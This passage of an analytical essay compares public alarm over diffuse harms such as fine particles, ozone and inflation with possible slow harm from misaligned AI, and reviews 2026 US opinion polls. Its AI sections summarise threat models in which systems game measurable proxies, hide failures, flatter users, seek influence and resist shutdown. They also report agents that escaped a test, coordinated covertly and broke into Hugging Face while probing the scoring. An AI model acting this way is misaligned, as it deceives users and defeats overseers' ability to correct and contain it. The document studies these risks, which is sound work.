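The estimate assumes the straight line continues at low levels of pollution. The EPA under President Donald Trump has questioned that assumption and, on 12 January 2026, stopped giving a dollar value to the health benefits of cutting fine particles. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026) quotes the agency's argument that past practice had given the public "false precision and confidence".

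Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the agency had reported uncertainty for decades, and that several panels of outside scientists had reviewed its methods and endorsed the straight line. They add that the analysis dropping the benefits had only six lines on uncertainty about costs. Hubbell once led the EPA team that built its software for estimating benefits, so he is defending his own work, but their criticism of the uneven treatment of costs and benefits is sound.

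The value of a statistical life has a smaller legal role here than people often assume. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, explains that the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its air quality standards every five years, and that the courts bar it from considering costs when it decides what level of pollution is safe enough. The agency's economists use the value of a statistical life to explain the decision to the public. When the EPA announced the 2024 limit, it claimed up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032, or about $10 million for each death prevented.

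Other rules do depend on weighing costs against benefits, and the change in 2026 could matter a great deal for them. The insurance trade magazine Carrier Management (2026) quotes W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's method, as warning that giving up such estimates would "undermine the rationale for all health, safety and environmental regulations".

Fine particles are regularly the subject of lawsuits, but they have never caused the sort of alarm that inflation did. Twenty-five Republican-led states and several business groups sued to overturn the 2024 limit. In November 2025 the EPA asked the court to strike the limit down, and on 26 June 2026 the judges unanimously refused. In July another court gave the agency until 6 February 2027 to name the areas that break the limit, according to *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026), a press release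 from the campaign group Center for Biological Diversity. The Kentucky Attorney General has asked the Supreme Court to review the June ruling.

This was possible without public alarm partly because the public had been alarmed earlier. Congress passed the modern Clean Air Act in 1970, when people in many cities could see and smell the smog and some 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day. The law required the EPA to protect people from air pollution in general, so when scientists later found that particles too small to see were killing people, the agency had to respond, and campaigners could sue if it did not.

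### Which conditions recur?

| Case | Image or threshold | Named victims | Personal experience | Organised claimants | Someone with a duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Map of the hole | No | No | Environmental groups | Partly, since treaty talks had begun |
| Horizon | No | Yes | Only the victims | Sub-postmasters' alliance | No |
| Inflation | Prices on the shelf | Not needed | Almost everyone | Not needed | Central banks |
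| Teenagers | No | Yes | Most parents | Parent campaigners | Not before the ban |
| Fine particles | No | No | Rarely recognised | Health and environmental groups | EPA |

Personal experience seems to be the most powerful cause of alarm. It was enough to alarm people about inflation, and in Australia it led to a law before researchers had agreed on the size of the harm. But people have to experience the harm itself, or something they believe is the harm. Millions of Americans breathe polluted air every day without connecting it to a relative's heart attack, so the experience doesn't alarm them.

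When most people had not experienced a harm themselves, someone had to make it visible to them. NASA's maps did this for ozone depletion, and a television drama did it for the Post Office's Horizon scandal. Both built on years of evidence and might have achieved little without it. Naming the victims had much less effect, as the sub-postmasters found after 2009.

Every case except inflation involved organised groups; nearly everyone noticed inflation's harm unaided. The groups matter partly because alarm fades and institutions move slowly. The sub-postmasters' alliance kept going for 14 years before the drama, and environmental groups are still in court over a limit that the EPA announced in 2024.

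Giving an agency a duty to act on a harm does little to alarm the public, but it can get the harm curbed without alarm. The EPA set its first limits on fine particles four years after the Harvard study, whereas the sub-postmasters waited 15 years after the *Computer Weekly* articles for a law to clear them. Inflation alarmed far more people than fine particles did, but in both cases an agency was already responsible for a measured level and had to explain itself if that level was too high.

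Alarm also did not guarantee an effective response. Australia's ban reduced the share of children using social media by about four percentage points in its first three months, while a standard few voters could name may, by the EPA's estimate, prevent thousands of deaths a year. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the ban is new and the EPA's figure is a prediction. Still, governments reacting to alarm have a reason to choose the measure people will notice soonest.

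### The harms that nobody raised

These five cases, like the disasters that led to laws, are famous because a response followed, so they may make the conditions in the table look more powerful than they are.

Suppose there had been 200 diffuse harms since 1980, and people had organised against 100 of them. Suppose also that five of those 100 caused public alarm, as did one of the other 100. Someone who studied only the six alarms would see that five involved an organised group and conclude that organising nearly always works, when it had failed 95 times out of 100. Organising did raise the chance of alarm from 1% to 5%, but a researcher would need all 200 cases to find that out.

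No complete list of diffuse harms exists, and any list would leave out the harms that nobody has discovered. Some known harms were discovered by luck. The British team in Antarctica had been recording ozone levels since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs of damaging the ozone layer. Merck found the clearest evidence against rofecoxib in a trial of whether it prevented bowel polyps. The geochemist Clair Patterson realised how far lead from petrol had spread because it kept contaminating the samples he was using to date the Earth. By then, companies had been selling leaded petrol since the 1920s.

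A fairer way to test the conditions would be to start with harms that scientists had measured for other reasons, such as the leading causes of death, and then check which ones had alarmed the public. The comparison of media attention with causes of death was a step in this direction, but even the fairer test could include only harms large enough to measure.

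## What would slow harm from misaligned AI look like?

CFCs and Horizon did harm for years, but governments could still step in once they accepted the evidence. Some researchers think slow harm from AI could be different, because people would gradually lose the power to step in. These researchers disagree about how that would happen and whether the AI systems involved would have to be misaligned.

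### Systems that pursue what is easy to measure

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is an early account of a slow failure. Christiano imagines that developers fail to make AI systems try to do what people want, and that businesses and governments use the systems widely anyway. He thinks the usual story, in which a malicious system surprises its creators and quickly takes over, is probably wrong.

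Christiano's argument depends on the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Trial and error can find the best way to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because each attempt gives a quick result. But it can't help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. Machine learning lets a system try a huge number of strategies, so he expects measurable goals to become much easier to reach and the others to lag behind.

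People will therefore give AI systems proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about. A police force that wants less crime might tell a system to reduce complaints and make residents feel safer. At first, better policing would do both. Later, Christiano expects, the system would get its results by hiding police failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating residents. Companies would increasingly profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Advisers would convince investors who tried to do good that they were succeeding when they were not.

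People would catch some of these failures, then choose better proxies or ban the worst abuses. But as the systems grew more complicated, people would need AI to design the fixes too, and that AI would again work towards something measurable. Reformers would eventually face opposition from millions of systems pursuing simple goals. Christiano doubts that there would be "any discrete point" at which people agreed that things had gone wrong.

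Christiano also describes a sudden failure that could follow. Training might produce some systems that seek influence. Such a system would do well in training because good results bring it more influence, so tests of its behaviour might not reveal the problem. It would make itself useful until people depended on automation so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster might then set off the collapse. Everyone would notice the collapse, but he thinks it would be too late to correct the mistake.

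### Losing influence to systems that do as they are told

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society even if no AI system sought power. In the paper's view, economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers have received around 60% of its income for more than a century. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Cultures need people to pass them on, so customs that badly damage a community tend to die out with it.

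People also influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues think the systems' dependence on people may matter more, and is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. The closest comparison is with states that rely on oil revenue, which need little tax from their citizens and can take less notice of them.

If AI becomes better and cheaper at most work, companies and governments that keep people in important roles will lose out to those that don't. Each decision to replace someone may be sensible for whoever makes it. The effects would then spread to other parts of society. Companies that profit from AI could lobby against rules on it, and a government that taxed those companies instead of workers would have less reason to listen to voters.

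Some remedies could make this worse. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, which would keep people fed. But citizens would then depend on the state while the state no longer depended on them.

People could lose influence over the economy without feeling poorer. Suppose an economy produces $100 a year and households direct $70 of it through their spending. If the economy grows tenfold and household spending doubles, people are twice as rich, but they direct only $140 of the $1,000, or 14%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy.

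The argument depends on the assumption that AI will eventually do nearly all work better than people. Earlier machines replaced particular tasks and people moved to others, which is partly why workers' share of income stayed so stable. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI could take the new tasks as well, which may be right but is a prediction. They presented a version of the work at a major machine learning conference as a position paper, a format for arguing a view without having to test it.

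### Small disruptions that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and caused by a misaligned system far more capable than people. An accumulative catastrophe results from many smaller disruptions that weaken institutions until a triggering event brings them down. She compares the accumulative kind to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

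Her main illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake media have made reasoned public debate almost impossible, and people censor themselves because they expect to be watched. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread and regional conflicts grow into wars. Governments cannot organise a joint response because their own countries are in crisis.

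This example fits Kasirzadeh's theory poorly in two ways. An attack that blacked out three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so the story does not show how much the earlier damage mattered. Testing that would require simulating the same attack on a strong society and a weakened one. Kasirzadeh calls for simulations of accumulating risk but did not run any. She also describes the process as a boiling frog scenario, but a society that had lost two-fifths of its jobs would have been alarmed long before the blackout.

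Kasirzadeh's decisive catastrophe and both of Christiano's failures require misaligned AI. Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe does not, because criminals, governments and companies could do most of the damage with AI systems that did what they wanted. Kulveit and colleagues go further and say that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system meets its specification.

The public would find it hard to tell a misaligned AI system from one that is doing what its operator intended. A police chief's AI system that has learned to bury complaints is misaligned if he wants less crime, but it is doing what he intended if he just wants the complaints to stop. Residents would see the number of complaints fall either way. They might be angry with the police, but they would have no reason to think that the AI had a goal of its own.

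### Why safety tests could miss a slow harm

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) examine harm from repeated everyday use, which is smaller and closer to the AI adviser. They argue that safety work underestimates harms that depend on a long history of use because it focuses on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They call this trajectory neglect and give three reasons for it.

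Slow harm from misaligned AI draws less attention partly because it is less salient. A catastrophe is easy to picture, and anyone can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a user's slow loss of confidence in her own judgement leaves no comparable record.

Slow harm can also be hard to attribute. If a user becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have caused the isolation, loneliness may have led the user to the assistant, or both.

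Slow harm from an AI assistant is harder to measure than a bad answer. Testers can score an answer against a clear standard, but to measure a change in a person they must choose an outcome, a starting point and a length of time. An average across users may also hide harm to one group.

Li and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply might be sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, but together they could make it harder for the user to consider other explanations. Suppose the user has 20 unrelated disputes and is equally likely to be right or wrong in each, and the assistant takes the user's side every time. A reviewer who reads one reply would see nothing unusual, because a fair assistant would also side with the user about half the time. But a fair assistant would side with the user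 in all 20 disputes only about once in a million times.

This position paper contains no new data. Li and colleagues do not measure how safety work is split between single outputs and long-term use, so they have not shown that long-term use is neglected. Someone could test the claim by counting how many published safety evaluations follow users for more than a day or two.

The studies Li and colleagues cite on extended use have mixed results. In a three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophantic AI, which flatters or agrees too readily, made people less satisfied with their real-life interactions. Fang and colleagues followed chatbot users for four weeks and found that the types of chatbot and conversation they assigned had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have been struggling already. De Freitas and colleagues found that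 AI companions briefly relieved loneliness. Li and colleagues acknowledge that repeated use can be good for people, and they describe their chain of harms as a possibility to test.

### Would anyone be alarmed?

The table compares these accounts using the same four questions as for earlier harms. The answers are judgements, because none of the AI harms has happened on the scale the researchers describe.

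| Account | Would it move people? | Would they notice? | Could they tie it to a cause? | Would news and politics take it up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, slow failure | Weakly, while people get richer | They would sense that something was wrong | Poorly, because it resembles ordinary fraud and lobbying | As separate scandals |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Lost jobs would, lost influence might not | Lost jobs yes, lost influence late | Partly, since employers may name AI when they cut jobs | Yes for jobs, rarely for influence |
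| Kasirzadeh, accumulative | Yes, as the disruptions grew | Each disruption, but perhaps not how they combined | For some disruptions | Yes, one disruption at a time |
| Li and colleagues | Rarely, as many users feel helped | Hardly | Hardly, without long studies | Only if a user came to obvious harm |

Losing influence differs from most of the harms considered so far because it has no victims in the usual sense. A ruined household has lost its savings, even if nobody knows why, but a voter whose government no longer needs her can still vote and may have more money than before. She mainly loses the ability to change things later, and she may not discover that until she tries.

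Attribution is also harder when no one person is responsible. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. With nobody obvious to blame, the public would react to it more as it does to radon than to nuclear waste, unless people decided to blame the companies that make AI.

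### Ways in which AI differs from earlier slow harms

CFCs were useful too, but few people saw their refrigerators as a reason to trust the chemical industry. In Christiano's account, AI systems learn to display prosperity, among other things. He expects people to grow richer for a while, and he notes that appearing prosperous is an easily measured goal. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect rapid growth to mask people's loss of influence.

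Wages could also mislead workers about the harm from AI. Kulveit and colleagues reproduce a simplified model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which AI takes over every task within a fixed period. Wages rise at first, because people are more productive at the tasks that remain, but collapse before automation is complete. Workers who judged AI by their pay would approve of it for much of the time when they could most easily limit it.

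People may also learn about the harm through AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to select, interpret and personalise much of the news and entertainment people see. Tobacco companies misled the public for decades, but they had to pay people to do it, and some of those people kept documents or talked to reporters. An AI system that summarised the news for millions could play down a subject without anyone giving an order, perhaps because its users stopped reading when the subject came up. Outsiders would struggle to spot this because, as Li and colleagues point out, a tailored exchange may be visible only to the user and the provider.

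Christiano's account also undermines the best remedy for harms that nobody protests about, which is to require an agency to act on measured levels of the harm, as with fine particles. That works only if the measurements stay accurate. If an AI system gets its results by lowering reported crime or distress rather than the actual amount of either, officials who depend on those reports will see an improvement as things get worse. Air-quality readings are hard to distort this way, but social problems are mostly measured by asking people or counting complaints.

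### Incidents and their triggers

Officials could require companies to report what went wrong with their AI systems, as they do after accidents. But Li and colleagues note that harm that builds up through many uses, unlike an unauthorised disclosure or a dangerous instruction, gives investigators no clear place to start.

A law might require a company to report, within 15 days, any case in which its AI probably caused a customer a serious financial loss. The adviser's company could truthfully say of nearly every ruined user that the adviser was probably not to blame, so it would file no reports even in a year when the adviser ruined 10,000 households.

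A rule could instead take effect when a measurement reaches a set level, as the limit on fine particles does. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several things to measure, including the share of the economy that goes to AI, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and how much popular content people still create. Kasirzadeh proposes bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system. A set limit would also give reporters an event to cover, such as the first year in which AI made more than half of all major corporate decisions, although the rise from 49% to 51% would matter no more than the rise from 47% to 49%.

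Nobody has said what the limits should be. Kasirzadeh's paper does not address the question, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that there is often no outside standard for judging how well a society serves its members. Companies would also dispute the figures, because when a manager approves an AI system's recommendation, it is rarely obvious who made the decision.

For harm to individual users, Li and colleagues recommend letting people report a sequence of conversations without picking out one offending sentence. They also want companies to state how long they followed users before claiming that a product was safe. Collecting this evidence requires someone to keep and read private conversations, and Li and colleagues warn that a safety measure could itself become a form of surveillance.

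### The case that people would react

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the gradual accounts treat the public as passive. He criticises Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, for describing only feedback that makes things worse and leaving out protest, organised opposition and conflict. Disruptive technology has often met resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s.

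Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance to AI, including hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data and the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike. Many of the threatened workers are highly skilled and may be better able to organise than weavers were. Polls show widespread unease about AI, so a visible loss of control would confirm what many people suspect.

Another of his points makes attribution less of a problem. When a company lays people off, he writes, whether AI was really the cause matters less than whom or what the public blames. As with inflation, the public could assign blame before economists settled the cause.

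Jedlička suggests that the expectation of very powerful AI could change society before any such system exists. People who believe that a threshold is approaching may organise to prevent AI from crossing it, and if they succeed, the prediction would turn out false. He calls such a disruption a social singularity if it is large enough to change how companies and governments develop AI.

His criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's account includes resistance, but it adds to the danger, because citizens who resist surveillance provoke governments into watching them more closely. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt and argue that AI could help a state predict and suppress unrest. Christiano expects "significant populist pushes for reform" but thinks most will be badly aimed. The disagreement is therefore about whether people would react to the right thing, and do so while they still had enough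 power to succeed.

The historical record only partly supports Jedlička on that question. The Luddites identified a real threat to their livelihoods and still lost. He concedes that such revolts often had little lasting direct effect, that current protests are too small to halt AI, and that a failed uprising can strengthen whoever it was meant to remove. He does not estimate how likely a reaction is to succeed. But he shows that any account in which people lose power gradually and smoothly has to explain why they would put up with it, and the existing accounts offer little explanation.

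### A slow harm may not be very slow

Shifting baselines hide a trend best when it takes decades, but "gradual" changes from AI might take only a few years. Christiano says he would be frightened even if people had several years to adjust, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that societies have changed radically within years before.

Kasirzadeh's scenario gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose the 40% of jobs disappear at a steady rate between 2028 and 2040, and people judge jobs as they judged the weather in the Twitter study, against the average from two to eight years earlier. In 2040, about 17 of those 40 percentage points would still seem abnormal. If the same losses took three years, about 38 points would seem abnormal by the end. Nobody has tested whether people's idea of normal changes as quickly for jobs as for weather, but almost any moving baseline would hide less of a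 faster change.

Faster harm would also leave less time to respond. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning about CFCs, and even the limits on fine particles took four years. A harm that unfolded over five years could be obvious to everyone and still be over before institutions could stop it.

### Incidents along the way

A slow process can also produce sudden events. Christiano gives the examples of an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears, and a law enforcement system that starts seizing resources to avoid being shut down. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a long history of use may contain recognisable incidents. Any of these incidents could become a focusing event and draw attention to the trend behind it.

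Such an event would teach people about the trend only if they saw it as an example of something larger. If a government shut down the fraudulent company and compensated its customers, it would have solved the visible problem, and people might then worry less about companies run by AI.

Christiano adds that if developers quickly fix every small failure, the medium-sized failures that would have persuaded people of the danger may never happen. Developers should still fix small failures, because leaving a system faulty in the hope of frightening people would be reckless. But a record without alarming failures is then weak evidence of safety, since a dangerous technology with diligent engineers could produce the same record as a safe one.

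### Would a warning slow a race?

Even a warning that alarmed everyone might change little if countries or companies are competing. Christiano expects that states that slowed down would "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". Kulveit and colleagues make the same argument about defence, economic planning and diplomacy, where governments that rely on people could lose ground to those that hand more power to AI.

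A simple example shows why alarm might not be enough. Two countries each choose whether to slow down. A country that carries on while its rival slows gains an advantage worth 5, and the rival loses 5. Each country that carries on also adds 2 to the danger that both face. An event then convinces both governments that the danger is twice as great, so they now believe that each country that carries on adds 4.

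| | Both slow down | Both carry on | One slows down alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country's loss before the warning | 0 | 4 | 7 for the country that slows |
| Each country's loss after the warning | 0 | 8 | 9 for the country that slows |

Both countries would be better off if both slowed down, before and after the warning. But if its rival carries on, each country loses more by slowing down than by carrying on too, so neither slows down. A country would slow down alone only if it thought its own contribution to the danger was worse than falling behind, which in this example means a contribution of more than 5.

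The warning does make an agreement more valuable. A treaty that both countries trusted each other to keep would have saved each country 4 before the event and would save it 8 afterwards. Alarm might therefore achieve little by pressing one government to stop, but more by pressing several to negotiate. The Montreal Protocol is an encouraging but limited precedent, because no country expected the chemicals it restricted to provide a military advantage.

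Jedlička thinks AI is unlikely to spread evenly, because Europe, China and the United States have different laws and institutions. Uneven adoption would help people notice a harm, since researchers could compare places that adopted AI early with places that held back. But the countries that held back would be at a disadvantage if they slowed down alone, and their governments would be under pressure to speed up adoption before researchers finished the comparison.

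An agreement would also have to come in time. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined that people had delegated work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. By then, he said, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop anyone who tried to take it back.

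## What about AI has alarmed the public so far?

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, a 16-year-old Californian who had taken his own life that April. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him during months of conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility.

Two months later OpenAI published an estimate of the share of ChatGPT's weekly users whose conversations show signs of suicidal planning. It was a small fraction of 1%, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of weekly users, and even 0.1% of 500 million is half a million people.

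Reporters covered both, but almost all of the legal and political response concerned named people. In September 2025 Adam's father told a Senate hearing about his son, and OpenAI introduced parental controls. In October California's governor signed a law requiring companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Later lawsuits also concerned particular users.

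Most of this response came before OpenAI published its estimate, so it isn't evidence that the public cares more about Adam Raine than about the half million. Legislators had introduced the California bill before Adam died, and the mother of another boy, who had used a different company's chatbot, campaigned for it.

Courts also need a plaintiff, so a statistic cannot lead to a lawsuit until some of the people it covers come forward. OpenAI's figure included users in distress whether or not ChatGPT had harmed them. Many of them would have felt the same without a chatbot, and some may have found it helpful.

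The Raines had transcripts of what the chatbot told their son, which gave reporters and senators a reason to connect his death with the product. A lawsuit also gives reporters several events to cover, such as the filing, the company's reply and the trial, whereas a company publishes an estimate only once.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Neither company knew at first, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI meant them to work in isolation, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn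 how the test was scored.

These agents were misaligned. The break-in was the kind of sudden, visible harm that Birkland calls a potential focusing event, and people discovered it without having to compare two rates.

OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August. In September, according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026), it cancelled the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. By then there were reasons for caution besides the break-in. Pointer also reports that agents from major technology firms had breached other private companies, research institutions and several government agencies. Early in September a researcher quit Anthropic, a rival developer, over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Soon afterwards the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said the industry should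 pace its work.

The government did less. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the break-in. At the end of September, six leading companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House that includes checks by independent auditors. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* notes that the agreement sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it. Congress had not agreed on any legislation when its members left to campaign for the November midterms.

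As often happens after a focusing event, the debate changed but federal law did not. In September Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a right-wing ally of President Donald Trump, headlined the same Washington forum on the dangers of AI, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. But a few months is too short to judge, since even after the *Exxon Valdez* spill Congress did not act until the following year.

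### Worry about harms with no event

If only sudden events worried people, the break-in would be their main fear about AI. Between 9 and 13 October 2026, ABC News, the *Washington Post* and the polling company Ipsos asked 2,545 American adults about several possible effects of AI's growth. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the share who saw a high risk of each.

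| Possible result | Share who saw a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Hacking came first, and it was the only risk on the list that had just produced a string of news stories. The break-in may be the reason, but without an earlier poll that used the same question, we can't tell whether the figure rose. The next three are diffuse harms that would build up over years and affect a great many people, yet most Americans regard each as a high risk. The 62% for loss of judgement is the most surprising, because a gradual loss has no victim a newspaper could photograph. Among people under 50, the figure was 67%.

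Worry about diffuse harms was also common before July. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults, 77% feared people would use AI to cause political chaos and 71% feared AI would put too many people permanently out of work (The Daily Star, *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows*). In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters from 17 to 20 April 2026, 63% thought AI mostly hurt people's privacy and 56% thought it mostly hurt job creation (Fox News, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*).

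Researchers at Chapman University in California regularly survey Americans about what they fear and how much, most recently in spring 2026. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reports that AI entered the top ten for the first time, with its harm to the political process ranked third and its harm to the economy seventh. Corrupt government officials came first, as they do every year. AI replacing people at work and AI damaging personal relationships were in the top 25.

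A fear's rank depends on which other fears are on the list, so it does not show how frightened anyone was. But the timing of the Chapman result shows that the break-in did not put AI in the top ten, and neither of the two AI fears there is about a sudden disaster.

### The same question before and after July

To find out what the break-in changed, we need a poll question asked in the same form before and after it. Quinnipiac University asks Americans whether AI will do more harm than good, or more good than harm, in their day-to-day lives.

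| Date of poll | Adults polled | Expected more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Not compared here | 44% |
| 19–23 March 2026 | 1,397 | 55% |
| 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 | 53% |

The April 2025 figure is derived from Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (2026), which reports a rise of 11 points by March. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the September result as little changed. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the September poll's sample, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Combined with the March poll's margin of 3.3, this gives a margin of about 4.8 points for the change between the two polls, so the true change was probably between a fall of seven points and a rise of three. The break-in might have made the public slightly more pessimistic,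 but by much less than the 11-point rise of the year before.

The question is not ideal here, because a person could find the break-in frightening and still expect AI to help with everyday tasks. A question from Reuters and Ipsos fits better. In a six-day poll of registered voters that ended on 5 October 2026, 62% said that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, roughly the same share as Reuters found in August 2025. The polls were 14 months apart, so opinion could have fallen and then recovered after July. Still, if losing control of AI had seemed a remote idea to most people before the break-in, we would expect the share to have changed.

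The evidence for reports of rising alarm in the autumn is thin. The share of adults telling Reuters and Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since they began asking in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of three points, so if the August poll was about as large, chance could produce a three-point rise. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also concludes, from a poll of 18 to 21 September, that worry was growing fast. That could be right without contradicting Quinnipiac, since people may come to think the risks more serious without expecting more harm in their own lives. If worry did grow, the resignations and warnings of September would be as likely a cause as the events of July.

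The steepest rise in these polls came before the break-in, and no single event caused it. The share of Americans telling Quinnipiac that AI will reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. The Pew Research Center, which asks about the next 20 years, found a smaller rise over a longer time. TechSpot's *Pew survey* reports that 71% expected fewer jobs in June 2026, up from 64% two years earlier. So diffuse harms can worry more and more people without a focusing event, at least when newspapers and company executives keep predicting them. Early in 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of an "unusually painful" disruption to the job market.

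Even after the break-in, people worried more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents doing so. In a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but even more worried that people would misuse it (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

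### How the wording changes the answer

Fear of human extinction seems to vary enormously from poll to poll, mostly because the questions differ. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Public First, polling for Politico, let people choose between degrees of risk (shares for each in Blaze Media, *Poll*, 2026). The magazine The Argument asked registered voters whether extinction from AI was likely (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). YouGov asked people in several Western countries to choose the three likeliest causes of extinction from a list (YouGov, *English-speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans*).

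| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Who answered | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September | 1,202 US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 US adults | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Reuters and Ipsos | 30 September–5 October | US registered voters | AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | 62% |
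| ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 US adults | High risk of human extinction | 33% |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 US registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| YouGov | Separate survey | Adults in several Western countries | AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 9–16% |

The American polls agree more closely than they seem to. Politico's 63% consists of 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. The first two groups add up to 37%, close to the 33% who told Ipsos the risk was high. Roughly a quarter to a third of Americans seem to think extinction from AI is a serious possibility, and perhaps another third will say it worries them if asked.

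The word "concerned" probably explains much of the gap. Someone who puts the chance of the end of humanity at one in a thousand can truthfully say it concerns them a great deal, and many will if people neglect probability when an outcome is dreadful. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes Quinnipiac's 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is a fair reading of "very concerned" but a looser one of "somewhat concerned", the answer nearly half of the 73% gave.

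YouGov's figure is low for a different reason. People could choose only three causes of extinction, and between 53% and 65% in each country chose nuclear war. A person could think extinction from AI quite likely and still put three other causes ahead of it. Because YouGov asked which causes were most likely, not how likely each was, its figure is a poor measure of how many people see a risk from AI, but it shows that AI is not the first thing that comes to mind when people think about the end of the world.

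Poll results also depend on whether a question offers a middle answer. Roser compared five polls that recruited people at random. Ipsos made people choose whether AI was good or bad for society, and 57% said bad while 42% said good. Pew let people say that they were equally concerned and excited. In its poll of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, 37% chose this middle answer, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned. The two questions differ in other ways too, but the negative share was only 5 points lower in Pew's poll, while the positive share was 33 points lower. Americans' enthusiasm for AI seems to be much less firm than their unease.

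Pew's older polls show the same shift. In 2021 about twice as many people were mainly concerned as were mainly excited, and by 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. In between, Pew changed the question's introduction from "artificial intelligence computer programs" to "artificial intelligence (AI)", but this is unlikely to explain so large a shift.

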